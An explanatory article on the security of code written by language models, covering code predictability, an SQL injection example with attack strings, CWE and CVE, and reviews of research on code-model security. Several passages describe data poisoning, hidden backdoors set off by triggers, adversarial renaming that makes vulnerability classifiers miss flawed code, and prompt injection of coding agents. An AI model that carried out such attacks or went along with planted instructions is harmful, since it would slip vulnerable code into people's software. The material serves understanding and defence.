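# The security and reliability of code written with language models

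## How language models write code and what makes code insecure

A code language model is a language model trained on source code, the text in which programmers write software. People use these models to write programs from a description, complete half-written ones, explain unfamiliar code and look for mistakes in it, and the models now produce much of the world's new software. Researchers study how far this code can be trusted, including the flaws in it, the ways an attacker can manipulate the models that write it, and the methods that programmers and AI companies use against both.

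Language models learn to write code from Big Code, the term Wong, Hang and colleagues (2023) use in *Natural Language Generation and Understanding of Big Code for AI-Assisted Programming* for the vast online stock of source code repositories, bug databases and code snippets. Models can learn from it only because programmers repeat themselves, and researchers had measured this repetition a decade before the current models existed.

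### Code as predictable text

Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) observed in *On the Naturalness of Software* that English permits endless variety, yet most of what people say is simple and repetitive, which is why statistical methods work so well for translation and speech recognition. Their naturalness hypothesis conjectured that the same is true of software. A programming language may be flexible and powerful in theory, but the programs people actually write are "mostly simple and rather repetitive", so a statistical model should be able to predict them. For example, a programmer who has typed `for(i=0;i<10` will usually continue with `;i++){`, and a model that has counted enough loops can predict this.

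To test the idea one needs a way of assigning probabilities to code. The first step is to cut a program into tokens, which are keywords, names, operators and brackets (current models often use fragments of these). A language model then gives a probability to any sequence of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ. The chain rule of probability breaks that one number into a series of smaller predictions, where the vertical bar means "given":

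p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model generates code one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same request can yield a safe program on one run and an unsafe one on the next. This makes it harder to measure how often a model writes unsafe code.

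Hindle and colleagues estimated the probabilities by counting. Their n-gram models assume that only the previous n − 1 tokens matter, so a trigram model (n = 3) looks back two tokens:

p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ≈ count(wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁ wᵢ) / count(wᵢ₋₂ wᵢ₋₁ followed by anything)

If the pair `i <` occurs 200 times in the training code and `10` follows it 50 times, the estimated probability of `10` is 1/4. (Wong and colleagues make small errors in their versions of these formulas, giving the length of the look-back as n and calling a pair of words a 3-gram.) A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows a trillion possible triples. Most of them appear in no collection of code, so a plain count gives them a probability of zero. Hindle and colleagues corrected for this with smoothing, a standard method that moves a little probability to sequences absent from the training code. Current models replace the table of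 counts with a neural network that can use thousands of earlier tokens. Companies then train these models further, for instance by rewarding code that passes tests, but the finished model still produces programs one token at a time.

The score for such a model is its cross-entropy, the average number of bits per token:

H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the loop above has reached `for(i=0;i<10;` and the next three tokens are `i`, `++` and `)`. A model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2 and 1, so their average is H = 4/3, or about 1.33 bits per token. This is about as difficult as choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens at each step, since 2 to the power 4/3 is about 2.5. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would score zero.

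Training on Big Code means adjusting the model until this number is low. The formula doesn't measure whether a program works or whether an attacker could break it. If programmers often make a certain mistake, a model that predicts the mistake scores better on their code than one that doesn't.

Hindle and colleagues trained models on 90 per cent of each of ten Java projects and a body of English text, then measured cross-entropy on the remaining 10 per cent, using ten different splits. For English, cross-entropy fell from about 10 bits per token with no context to just under 8 with long contexts. For Java, it fell much further, to between 3 and 4 bits with a few tokens of context and below 2 in some cases. If every distinct token in a Java project were equally likely, it would be between 13 and 17 bits.

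Java's small, rigid grammar does not fully explain how well the models predicted Java code. The researchers trained a model on each of ten projects and tested it on the other nine. Code from the same project was always easier to predict than code from elsewhere, although the grammar was identical, so the models had also learned each project's own names and habits. The experiment does not show how much of the gap in predictability between Java and English comes from grammar. The comparison with English was also a little unequal, since the English text mixed many authors and genres while each Java project came from one community of developers.

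Hindle and colleagues also built an add-on for the Eclipse programming editor that combined their n-gram model's suggestions for the next token with Eclipse's own. They tested it by replaying 200 held-out files from five projects. With two suggestions shown at a time, the add-on saved 68,798 keystrokes and Eclipse alone saved 42,743, a gain of 61 per cent. With ten suggestions, the gain was 27 per cent. No programmers took part, so the figures measure how well the model predicted and are only weak evidence of how much faster anyone would work. Eclipse used the rules of Java to list the tokens that could legally come next, while the n-gram model suggested those that usually did. Code language models descend from the n-gram method, and what usually comes next in public code is not always what a careful programmer would write.

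### From completion tools to coding agents

Completion tools are the direct successors of that Eclipse add-on. They propose the next line or function inside the editor while the programmer types. GitHub Copilot, one of the first with many users, ran on OpenAI's Codex model. The programmer sees each proposal and accepts or rejects it.

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can read a project's files, edit them, run commands, test its work and try again when a test fails. A person may give it one instruction and come back to find changes in dozens of files. In vibe coding, someone asks an agent for software in plain language and accepts the result without reading the code.

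For security, the difference is how much of the code anyone looks at before it runs. A vibe coder's only check is to try the program and see whether it seems to work, which will almost never reveal some well-known flaws.

### One database query, written twice

The following example adapts one from MITRE's *CWE-89*, a reference entry on one of the oldest flaws in web software. (MITRE is an American non-profit organisation that maintains a public catalogue of such flaws.) A website keeps a table of items, each with an owner, and lets logged-in users search their own items by name. The program has to put a question to the database in SQL, the usual language for such questions. Here is one way to do it in Python:

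```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner +
             "' AND itemname = '" + name + "'")
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

And here is another:

```python
def find_items(db, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?"
    return db.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

When a user called wiley searches for `lamp`, both programs return only wiley's lamp. A programmer who tried this search in both would see no difference.

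Now wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The first program glues this text into the query, and the database receives:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

The apostrophe after `name` closes the quotation early, so the rest of what wiley typed becomes part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is true for every row, so the database returns every user's items. This attack is called SQL injection. The second program sends the query and the search text separately, with question marks as placeholders for the values. The database then looks for an item whose name is exactly `name' OR 'a'='a` and finds none.

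SQL injection can do worse than expose other people's data. On database servers that accept several commands in a row, an attacker can empty the `items` table by typing `name'; DELETE FROM items; --`. MITRE also describes a Microsoft database function that lets an injected query run commands on the server itself.

The joined query has a second defect: if an honest user searches for `O'Reilly`, the apostrophe breaks the query and the program fails. MITRE uses this name to explain why filtering the input is a poor substitute for placeholders. A filter that allows apostrophes leaves the query open to attack, and one that removes them stores the wrong name. Aasland, Gerlach and Melotti (2022), in *Extract placeholders howto from sqlite3 tutorial*, added to the tutorial for Python's built-in database library the instruction to "always use placeholders" when binding values to a query. The safe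 version therefore requires no specialist knowledge and no more code than the unsafe one.

Repetition in code helps attackers as well as language models. MITRE reports that in 2008 attackers compromised a large number of web servers with a single injection string, which worked against many different programs.

### CWE and CVE

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Two public lists give researchers common names for such flaws. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records vulnerabilities in particular products, each under its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues the types of mistake behind them. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* traces CWE to a project that sorted more than 1,500 CVE records into about 290 recurring types; the first public draft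 of CWE followed in March 2006. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* now contains 956 weaknesses.

SQL injection (CWE-89) ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before, even though it has a simple remedy. MITRE based the ranking on its analysis of 39,080 CVE records.

Intruder's *CVE-2026-60137* (2026) describes an SQL injection vulnerability from July 2026 in WordPress, the website software. WordPress placed one search parameter directly into a query without cleaning it. On its own, the flaw could be exploited only if a careless plug-in or theme passed along untrusted input, and it received a severity score of 5.9 out of 10. Combined with a second vulnerability, it let attackers run their own code on a plain WordPress installation. Four days after publication, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as exploited. Constantin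 (2026), in *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*, reported mass attacks, with AI used both to find the flaw and to build the attack. Because of cases like this, Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises considering actual exploitation and exposure as well as the severity score when deciding what to repair first.

The number of CVEs in 2026 is a poor measure of how insecure software has become. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the firm is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws. More searching turns up more old flaws, whoever wrote the code. The share of CVEs that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, so the number exploited has grown with the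 total.

### Three kinds of check

Researchers mostly use automated checks to test whether a generated program is safe, and the result depends heavily on which check they choose.

A functional test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the output with what the programmer wanted. Searching for `lamp` is a functional test, and both versions of the query pass it. A tester who also searched for `O'Reilly` would see the joined query fail, but would probably report a bug in handling apostrophes rather than a flaw that lets an attacker access the database.

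A security test is an automated attack on the finished program. For example, it enters `name' OR 'a'='a` into the search box and checks whether other users' items come back. The program with the joined query fails this test, and the version with placeholders passes. Such a test gives direct evidence of a vulnerability, but somebody has to write an attack for each task, and the test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. A third program might join its queries but neutralise every apostrophe. It would pass this test, but if another of its queries searches by item number, with no quotation marks around the value, an attacker could type `1 OR 1=1`, which needs no apostrophe. MITRE lists unquoted fields among the standard ways to get around this kind of defence.

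A static analyser searches the text of a program for suspicious patterns without running it. A simple rule would flag any query that a program assembles with plus signs, which would catch both the first version above and the one that cleans apostrophes. Analysers can scan thousands of programs in the time it takes to write a few good attacks, but the patterns they flag are not always vulnerabilities. Hindle and colleagues give the example of `strcat`, a C function that appends text without checking whether there is room for it. They write that its presence is evidence of a possible overflow, but not proof of one. An analyser may likewise flag a query joined from fixed pieces that no outsider can influence, and it may miss a dangerous query if the pieces are joined far from where the query runs. A study that counts an analyser's warnings can therefore report a quite different rate of insecurity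 from one that counts successful attacks, even for the same model.

### Two questions called "security"

Papers on the security of code language models deal with two separate problems, often under the same title. The first is whether the code a model writes is safe. If an honest developer asks for a search function and gets the joined query, the product is vulnerable even though nobody has tampered with anything. The second is whether an attacker can make the model itself misbehave, for example by planting material in the public code on which a company will train its next model (data poisoning), or by hiding instructions in a file or web page that a coding agent will read while working (prompt injection).

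That last attack has the same structure as the database example. SQL injection works because a database receives commands and a stranger's text in one string and has no way to separate them. A language model also receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one sequence of tokens, and next-token prediction has no equivalent of the question mark placeholder that keeps commands and text apart in a SQL query.

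An attacker can manipulate a model to get vulnerable code into somebody's product. The resulting code, such as a database query built unsafely by joining strings, may be identical to what the model would have written by accident, in which case a static analyser or security test has the same chance of catching it. Training a model to write safer code would reduce the accidents, but a developer who faces a deliberate attack also has to control what goes into the training data and what the agent reads.

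## How the research area grew, according to its reviews

Wong and colleagues covered both kinds of security in two paragraphs of their 2023 review. Most of the review describes seven uses of code language models: writing code from a description, completing it, translating it into another programming language, repairing it, summarising it, finding defects in it and finding duplicated passages. It closes with five challenges: computing costs, measuring quality, software security, software piracy (Microsoft and OpenAI faced lawsuits over training on open-source code) and integrating models into the tools programmers already use.

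In their passage on security, Wong and colleagues describe three dangers. A model may write vulnerable code, such as code with an SQL injection flaw or a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker may poison the training data so that the model produces malicious code. And people who cannot program may use a model to make a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. Wong and colleagues recommend testing generated code before using it in a real system, and checking the training data for malicious code and bias. They give no figures for how often these things happen, and neither remedy addresses people who set out to make malware.

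They also list eight earlier surveys, from 2019 to 2023. Two are about security, and both cover analyzing existing code for flaws. None of the eight is about the safety of code that a model writes.

### Attacks on the models

*Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a systematic review of research on poisoned training data and other attacks on code language models. In a systematic review, the reviewers report their search terms, their rules for including papers, and how many papers remained after each step. They searched six databases with 407 combinations of keywords and found 12,142 different papers. After they removed everything that was not an English-language technical paper from a journal or conference, 7,218 remained. Of those, 461 used a code language model, and only 60 of the 461 proposed a way to attack or defend one. The reviewers found eight more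 by following citations to and from the 60.

The 68 papers date from 2018 to August 2024. Only six had appeared by the end of 2020, one of them in 2018, but researchers have produced ten or more every year since. Although the subject is security, security venues published only ten of the 68 papers (14.7 per cent). Software engineering conferences and journals published 35.3 per cent, AI venues 16.2 per cent and other venues 11.8 per cent. The remaining 22.1 per cent were available only on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review.

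Fifty-six papers are about attacks. Sixteen of them cover backdoors, where an attacker plants hidden bad behaviour in a model and later sets it off with a particular input pattern, called the trigger. The other 40 cover adversarial edits, which are small changes to a model's input that keep the input's meaning but cause the model to make a mistake. For example, an attacker might rename a variable in vulnerable code so that a model trained to detect such code misses it.

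Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers regard adversarial edits as a matter of robustness, meaning how well a model copes with unusual input. They count such edits as security because an attacker can use them to control what the model outputs. This decision added 40 papers, more than half the total, to a review that would otherwise have had at most 28.

The models in these experiments were old even at the time. Twenty-four of the papers tested CodeBERT, a Microsoft model from 2020 that researchers mainly use to search and classify code, and one tested GPT-4. It is unclear how many of the attacks would work on a current model that writes whole programs. The search terms are also dated, since the eleven security keywords include "backdoor attack", "data poisoning" and "adversarial example" but not "prompt injection".

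### Making the output safer

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed research on whether the code a model writes is safe. "SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", security researchers' term for a review that tries to put a field in order. The reviewers searched five bibliographic databases and arXiv for work from 2021, the year of Codex and Copilot, to June 2026. They included only studies that used a model to write, complete, repair or transform code, had security as a main aim, and checked the resulting code for security in some way. They accepted preprints that gave enough detail to judge the method.

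The reviewers do not say in their method section how many papers they found or rejected, so nobody can use the review to measure the field's growth. They classify methods by when each one acts. Some researchers add security advice or examples to the prompt, some retrain the model, some restrict which tokens the model can choose as it generates code, and some check the finished code and send it back for repair. Most of the paper reports the reviewers' own experiments on whether models apply the secure coding rules they have learned.

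*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) has a much wider scope. It reviews techniques for improving three qualities of model-written code other than whether it works: readability and ease of maintenance, efficiency (speed and memory use), and security. The search covered July 2021 to October 2026 and yielded 628 studies. Of these, 335 addressed efficiency, 182 security and 130 readability or maintenance, with some addressing more than one. Only one of the 628 dates from 2021 or 2022. The number of studies per year more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 count had passed the 2025 total by mid-October.

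Kadam is the sole author and used AI to screen and read the papers. The database searches returned 6,942 different records. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 read their titles and abstracts and kept anything it judged relevant or uncertain. A cheaper model, Claude Haiku 5.5, then rejected papers whose full text clearly broke the review's inclusion rules. Opus 5.5 read the rest, decided which to include, and recorded their methods and results. Kadam reviewed the decisions, rejected 11 of the 644 studies the models had accepted, and removed five more as duplicates.

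To find out how often the AI was wrong, an engineer repeated some of the work without seeing its answers. The two agreed on 91.4 per cent of 322 titles and abstracts. Two screeners who reject most papers will often agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Kappa was 0.78 for titles and abstracts and 0.69 for full papers, where the raw agreement was 80.1 per cent. The AI had rejected two of the 53 titles and abstracts the engineer would have kept. The engineer and the AI agreed less often, 79.1 per cent of the time, on whether a technique had raised or lowered a given quality. Kadam therefore gives a range for each count that depends on those judgements.

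Missing papers are a bigger problem for Kadam's review than the AI's mistakes. Kadam could not obtain 687 of the 1,777 papers chosen for full reading, many of them behind paywalls, and left them all out. Kadam also checked the search against papers from 21 conferences and journals, and found that it had picked up 55 relevant papers and missed 16, or about 23 per cent. The 628 studies in the review are therefore best treated as a large sample of the field. About 59 per cent of them are preprints, but a recount using only the peer-reviewed studies gave almost the same results.

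### Where the reviewers drew the line

| | Chen and colleagues | Patir and colleagues | Kadam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period searched | 2018 to August 2024 | 2021 to June 2026 | July 2021 to October 2026 |
| Studies included | 68 | not stated | 628 (182 on security) |
| Poisoned data and backdoors | yes | only if the aim is safer code | no |
| Adversarial edits | yes | only if the aim is safer code | no |
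| Methods for safer generated code | only as a defence of the model | yes | yes |
| Finding flaws in existing code | no | only if the model also fixes them | no |
| Readability and efficiency of code | no | no | yes |
| Using models to make malware | no | no | no |

Because of these differences, someone who read only Chen and colleagues would learn a lot about fooling a model with renamed variables, but little about how often an honest request produces a vulnerable program. Someone who read only Patir and colleagues could plan a defence without considering that an attacker might have gained access to the training data. All three later reviews leave out one of the three dangers in the 2023 review, the use of models to make malware. Researchers do study it, but these reviewers treat it as a separate subject.

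The reviews classify a few papers differently. For example, Chen and colleagues list SVEN, a 2023 method for steering a model towards safe code, as a defence against attacks, while Patir and colleagues list it as a way of training models to write better code.

Research on finding flaws in existing code is a large area of its own, which all three reviews mostly leave out. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, surveyed papers from 2025 in leading software engineering venues. They list 24 on detecting or repairing vulnerabilities and nine on generating code. Researchers who study generation mostly use Python, whereas those who study detection mostly use C and C++, in which memory errors such as buffer overflows are common. Results from one group may therefore be of little use to the other.

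Other reviews divide the subject differently. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) draws on assessments of Copilot's security and studies of the mistakes models make when translating programs between programming languages. Tony and colleagues, whose work Kadam describes, reviewed only the wording of prompts for secure code. Sun and colleagues reviewed 109 studies of qualities other than correctness and held workshops with people in industry. They found that researchers concentrate on security, efficiency and maintainability, while practitioners care most about maintainability and readability. In 2026, Chochlov, English and Buckley published a review of 30 reviews. They concluded that models' accuracy is high on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), but that there is little evidence it carries over to real work.

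### What the reviewers call open

Chen and colleagues describe attackers as ahead of defenders. Defenders who search training data for poisoned samples flag too many clean ones, and methods for removing a backdoor after training require too many resources as models grow and can worsen the model's normal performance. But attackers also face open problems. They cannot control the training of closed models such as GPT-4, and planting a backdoor in a large open model takes substantial resources. Researchers also lack a good measure of how well a trigger is hidden. Some adversarial edits meant to preserve a program's meaning change it, so a model's error on the edited program is weak evidence that the model is vulnerable.

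Patir and colleagues see the tests as the main weakness. Most benchmarks consist of short functions, usually in Python, that each contain one type of weakness. Many researchers score the results with a static analyser, so a good score may mean only that the analyser missed a flaw. Few benchmarks involve attacking a complete, working application, and almost none can show whether a model failed because it had not learned a rule or because it did not apply it.

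They propose five remedies. Developers of these systems should run functional tests and attacks while the model is working and show it the failures. Developers should also turn general rules into instructions for the exact place in the program where untrusted input can do damage, and change as little of the program as possible so that it still works. Training examples should explain why a flaw can be exploited. Researchers should publish several scores, because a program that does nothing can still score well on security alone.

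The complaint about static analysers has good support. In eight of the nine papers on code generation that Firouzi and Ghafari list, the researchers used these tools, and in four nobody checked the results. Firouzi and Ghafari had people check 1,080 generated programs and found that two popular analysers were wrong about more than a third of them.

Kadam also complains that few studies checked for side effects. Apart from correctness, which 84 per cent measured, only 70 of the 628 studies (11 per cent) measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve. Most researchers would therefore not have noticed if a method made code safer but also slower or harder to read. Only 33 per cent of the studies considered whether the model might have seen the test tasks during training, and 17 per cent had people evaluate the output. Kadam wants researchers to measure security, speed and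 readability along with correctness, and to use tasks newer than the model's training data. They should also report how many times they ran the model, because someone who runs it ten times may get better code simply by choosing the best result. Kadam also re-tested 66 of the techniques under a common protocol.

Kadam also proposes measuring the quality of code that models write when the prompt doesn't mention quality. Several existing benchmarks include a request for quality in the prompt, so a high score may only show that the model follows instructions. Vibe coders are unlikely to request safeguards such as placeholders in their database queries.

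Models also change faster than researchers can publish. Kadam argues that testing a technique on GPT-3.5 in 2023 provides little evidence of its value for a reasoning model in 2026, and the reviews contain plenty of results from older models. Firouzi and Ghafari list 33 papers from 2025. Researchers used GPT-4 or its variants in 16 of them, GPT-3.5 in 13, and OpenAI's reasoning models in only two. Even Patir and colleagues, writing in June 2026, ran their main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model from 2024, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Old results may still hold, since newer models also learn from public code, but researchers have to repeat the experiments to find out.

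### Who produces the evidence

University researchers wrote most of these reviews. Chen and colleagues work at Nanjing University and Nanyang Technological University, and Patir and colleagues work at the University at Buffalo. AI companies make the most widely used models and some of the tests, such as HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Because outsiders cannot inspect or alter the training of closed models, academic work on poisoned data depends heavily on small open models. This is probably one reason CodeBERT appears so often.

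Some of the funding comes from companies. Wong and colleagues had a Google Faculty Award and a grant from Singapore's Ministry of Education. Kadam's employer, the software company Cerby, paid for the 2026 review, and the engineer who checked the AI's decisions is Kadam's colleague. Kadam discloses both facts and promises to release the prompts, decisions and data so that outsiders can check them.

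Companies that sell code-checking tools have a more direct interest in the results, because they stand to gain if customers worry about AI-written code. Sonar, which makes the static analyser SonarQube, reported that a newer model passed more benchmark tests than its predecessor but produced more severe bugs. GitClear, which sells software for analysing programmers' work, reported that a growing share of new code was copied and pasted. Kadam presents both companies' figures as background and does not use them to judge any technique. The companies may still be right, since university researchers who studied projects that had adopted the AI code editor Cursor also found a lasting rise in analyser warnings. Academic researchers also use vendors' tools, and three of the nine generation papers in Firouzi and Ghafari's survey relied on SonarQube.

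Commercial interests also influence how priorities are set. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank what the field of AI security should do next. Research on generating secure code came fifth in importance. A national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems came first, and rules for what AI agents may do came third. Most of the top ten concern protecting AI systems, so the experts were ranking secure code against very different problems.

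Three of the authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems for a fee, and another co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several recommendations match what these companies sell, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. They say the overlap covers five of the ten top priorities, including auditing protocols for AI companies and permission rules for agents. Secure code generation is not among those they name, so there is less reason to doubt its ranking than some of the others. The research institute RAND also had independent reviewers check the methods and recommendations for bias. The ranking is still the opinion of a small group of experts, not evidence of how much harm insecure generated code has caused.

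## Model families and the data they are trained on

CodeBERT, which appears often in the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, turns code into numbers for a second, much smaller program to use. It does not write programs itself. Copilot and its successors take in text and produce more text. Both kinds are transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models, but they fail in different ways.

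### Three designs

A transformer works through attention. For each token, the network gives a weight to every other token available to it, then combines information from them in proportion to the weights. In the joined database query shown earlier, attention can link the word `query` in the last line to the line where the program built it. In an encoder, each token can use information from the whole input, while in a decoder it can use only what came before, because a decoder predicts what comes next.

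CodeBERT has only an encoder. It learned to guess hidden tokens in a function and to spot tokens that had been replaced with plausible alternatives (*CodeBERT*, 2020). Decoders instead learn by predicting the tokens that follow, the task Chen and colleagues describe. CodeBERT's training data included functions paired with written descriptions, so the model can match an English search request to a piece of code. GraphCodeBERT adds information about how the parts of a program relate, such as where a variable gets its value. To use either model to label code as "vulnerable", for example, a researcher has to add a classifier and train it on labelled examples.

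Encoder-decoder models read an input with one half and write an output with the other, which suits translation, repair and summaries. PLBART and CodeT5 are the best-known examples for code. According to *A Syntax-Guided Multi-Task Learning Approach for Turducken-Style Code Generation* (2023), CodeT5's training included filling in missing stretches of code, picking out the names programmers had chosen, restoring those names when masked, and converting between code and descriptions. *Dr. Boot* (2025) gives CodeT5's maximum input during training as 512 tokens, which is enough for a function but not for a project. Longer inputs take more computation because attention compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

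Codex, CodeGen, StarCoder and Code Llama are decoder-only models. They continue whatever text they receive, so a programmer can get a function by supplying its first line or a comment describing it. These models generate code using only the text that comes before it, but StarCoder and some versions of Code Llama can also complete code in the middle of a file because they were trained on files rearranged to put the text after a gap before the missing piece.

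| Design | What it can see | What it puts out | Examples | Typical security failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | the whole input | numbers, or a label from an added classifier | CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT | vulnerable code gets the label "safe" |
| Encoder-decoder | the whole input and the output so far | new text based on the input | CodeT5, PLBART | a translation or repair contains a flaw |
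| Decoder-only | all earlier text | a continuation | Codex, CodeGen, StarCoder, Code Llama | the new code contains a flaw |

The boundaries are loose. *CodeT5+* (2023) describes a single model that can work as an encoder-decoder, as a decoder alone, or as an encoder that feeds a yes-or-no classifier. The security question depends on which of these outputs somebody uses, and the training formulas show why. For one example, they are:

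classifier: loss = −log p(correct label | whole program)

generator: loss = −Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Failures are easier to count in a vulnerability classifier than in a code generator. Suppose a classifier flags any function with a predicted probability of being vulnerable above 0.5. An attacker who renames a few variables and lowers a function's score from 0.58 to 0.48 avoids detection, although the function is as dangerous as before. Researchers can count such failures exactly because each program has one correct label. A generator has no decision threshold, and its loss has a term for every token. Many different programs would also satisfy the same request, and somebody has to examine the result to determine whether it is safe.

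### General models and the late-2026 line-up

OpenAI made the first Codex by training its general language model GPT-3 further on Python code from GitHub. Most programmers now use general models, which companies train on both prose and code and then reward for solving tasks. Many are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The same model, run as an agent, may write a function, review it and label it safe. It can therefore make both kinds of mistake in the table and act on them by running commands.

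The best models are closed, so customers can use them only through the company that made them. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Others can then run and modify the model on their own computers (Krywko 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the best open-weight score, 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

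Other estimates put open-weight models further behind. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a four-month estimate from Mozilla. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model on cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. Three months is therefore a fair figure for general ability but probably too short for security work. All these comparisons use released models, and companies may have had better unreleased ones.

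It is harder to say which closed model writes the best code. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra lead the research group Epoch AI's general index, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither did the group's own work tasks to the standard it sets for an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) judged it bad at software engineering in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*.

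The software around the model matters too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested eight combinations of model and agent software on private company code, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. The best combination, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code, solved 38.8 per cent. The test had only ten tasks, and it came out before Fable 5.2. Companies' own scores are often harder to interpret. Marie complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) that companies publish these scores with very little detail about the prompts, tools and number of attempts.

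### The public collections of code

Wong and colleagues list training corpora and test sets in one table of "Big Code" datasets. The table includes CodeSearchNet with 2 million samples, The Pile with 211 million and CodeParrot with 22 million. It also includes two sets of test problems, HumanEval and the much larger APPS, which has 10,000 problems. Training a model on the test problems makes its results unreliable, since it may reproduce answers from its training data. The sample counts are also hard to compare, because a sample can be a function, a whole file, a web page or an exam problem. The table gives The Pile's language as Python, but most of The Pile is English prose.

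| Corpus | Size | Source | Copies | Licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeSearchNet (2019) | about 6 million functions in six languages, 2 million of them with descriptions | GitHub projects that other projects use | near-copies removed | only those allowing redistribution |
| The Pile (2020) | 825 GiB of text, about 95 GiB of it from GitHub | 22 sources, including GitHub projects with over 100 stars | removed in some parts only | no filter |
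| CodeParrot (2022) | 22 million Python files before cleaning | Google's copy of open-source GitHub projects | exact copies removed | any open-source licence |
| The Stack (2022) | 3.1 TB in 30 languages, later expanded | 137 million GitHub repositories | separate version of about 1.5 TB without near-copies | permissive only |
| The Stack v2 (2024) | 67.5 TB, or 32.1 TB without copies, in over 600 languages | the Software Heritage archive | separate version without copies | permissive, or none found |

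CodeBERT was trained on CodeSearchNet, and CodeT5 on CodeSearchNet plus additional C and C# code. Salesforce trained CodeGen first on The Pile and then on more code. BigCode, the research collaboration that created The Stack, trained StarCoder on it and StarCoder2 on the dataset's second version.

Programmers constantly copy one another's files, so a raw download of GitHub contains the same code many times over. Exact copies are easy to find, but a file with one changed comment needs a measure of similarity. The usual method is to cut each file into short overlapping runs of tokens and compare the two sets of runs, A and B:

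J(A, B) = runs in both files / runs in either file

If two files have 100 different runs each and share 90, their Jaccard similarity, J, is 90/110, or about 0.82. Comparing every pair among millions of files is impractical, so *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) used MinHash, which gives each file a short fingerprint. The chance that two fingerprints agree at any one position equals J. The filter then compares only files whose fingerprints partly match. Because it measures only similarity, it may keep a file with an SQL injection flaw and discard the repaired version, which may differ by a single line.

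A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache, allows almost any reuse as long as the copyright notice stays with the code. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also requires people who distribute a modified version to release it under the same terms. When BigCode built The Stack, a corpus of code for training models, it used software to detect licences, left out copyleft code and let programmers ask for the removal of their work. The second version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024), also includes files for which BigCode found no licence. This made the corpus larger but weakened the legal case for it, since code without a licence is normally under full copyright. Choosing only MIT-licensed code would still leave a legal question, because a model that reproduces a function usually leaves out the copyright notice.

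Companies disclose far less about the data behind their leading models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to say how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the training content. The official template requires types of data, broad size ranges and the most heavily used web domains, but not a list of repositories or files. An outsider may therefore learn that a model was trained on code from GitHub, but cannot check whether a particular vulnerable file was included. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal its training data either.

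### Flaws and passwords in the training data

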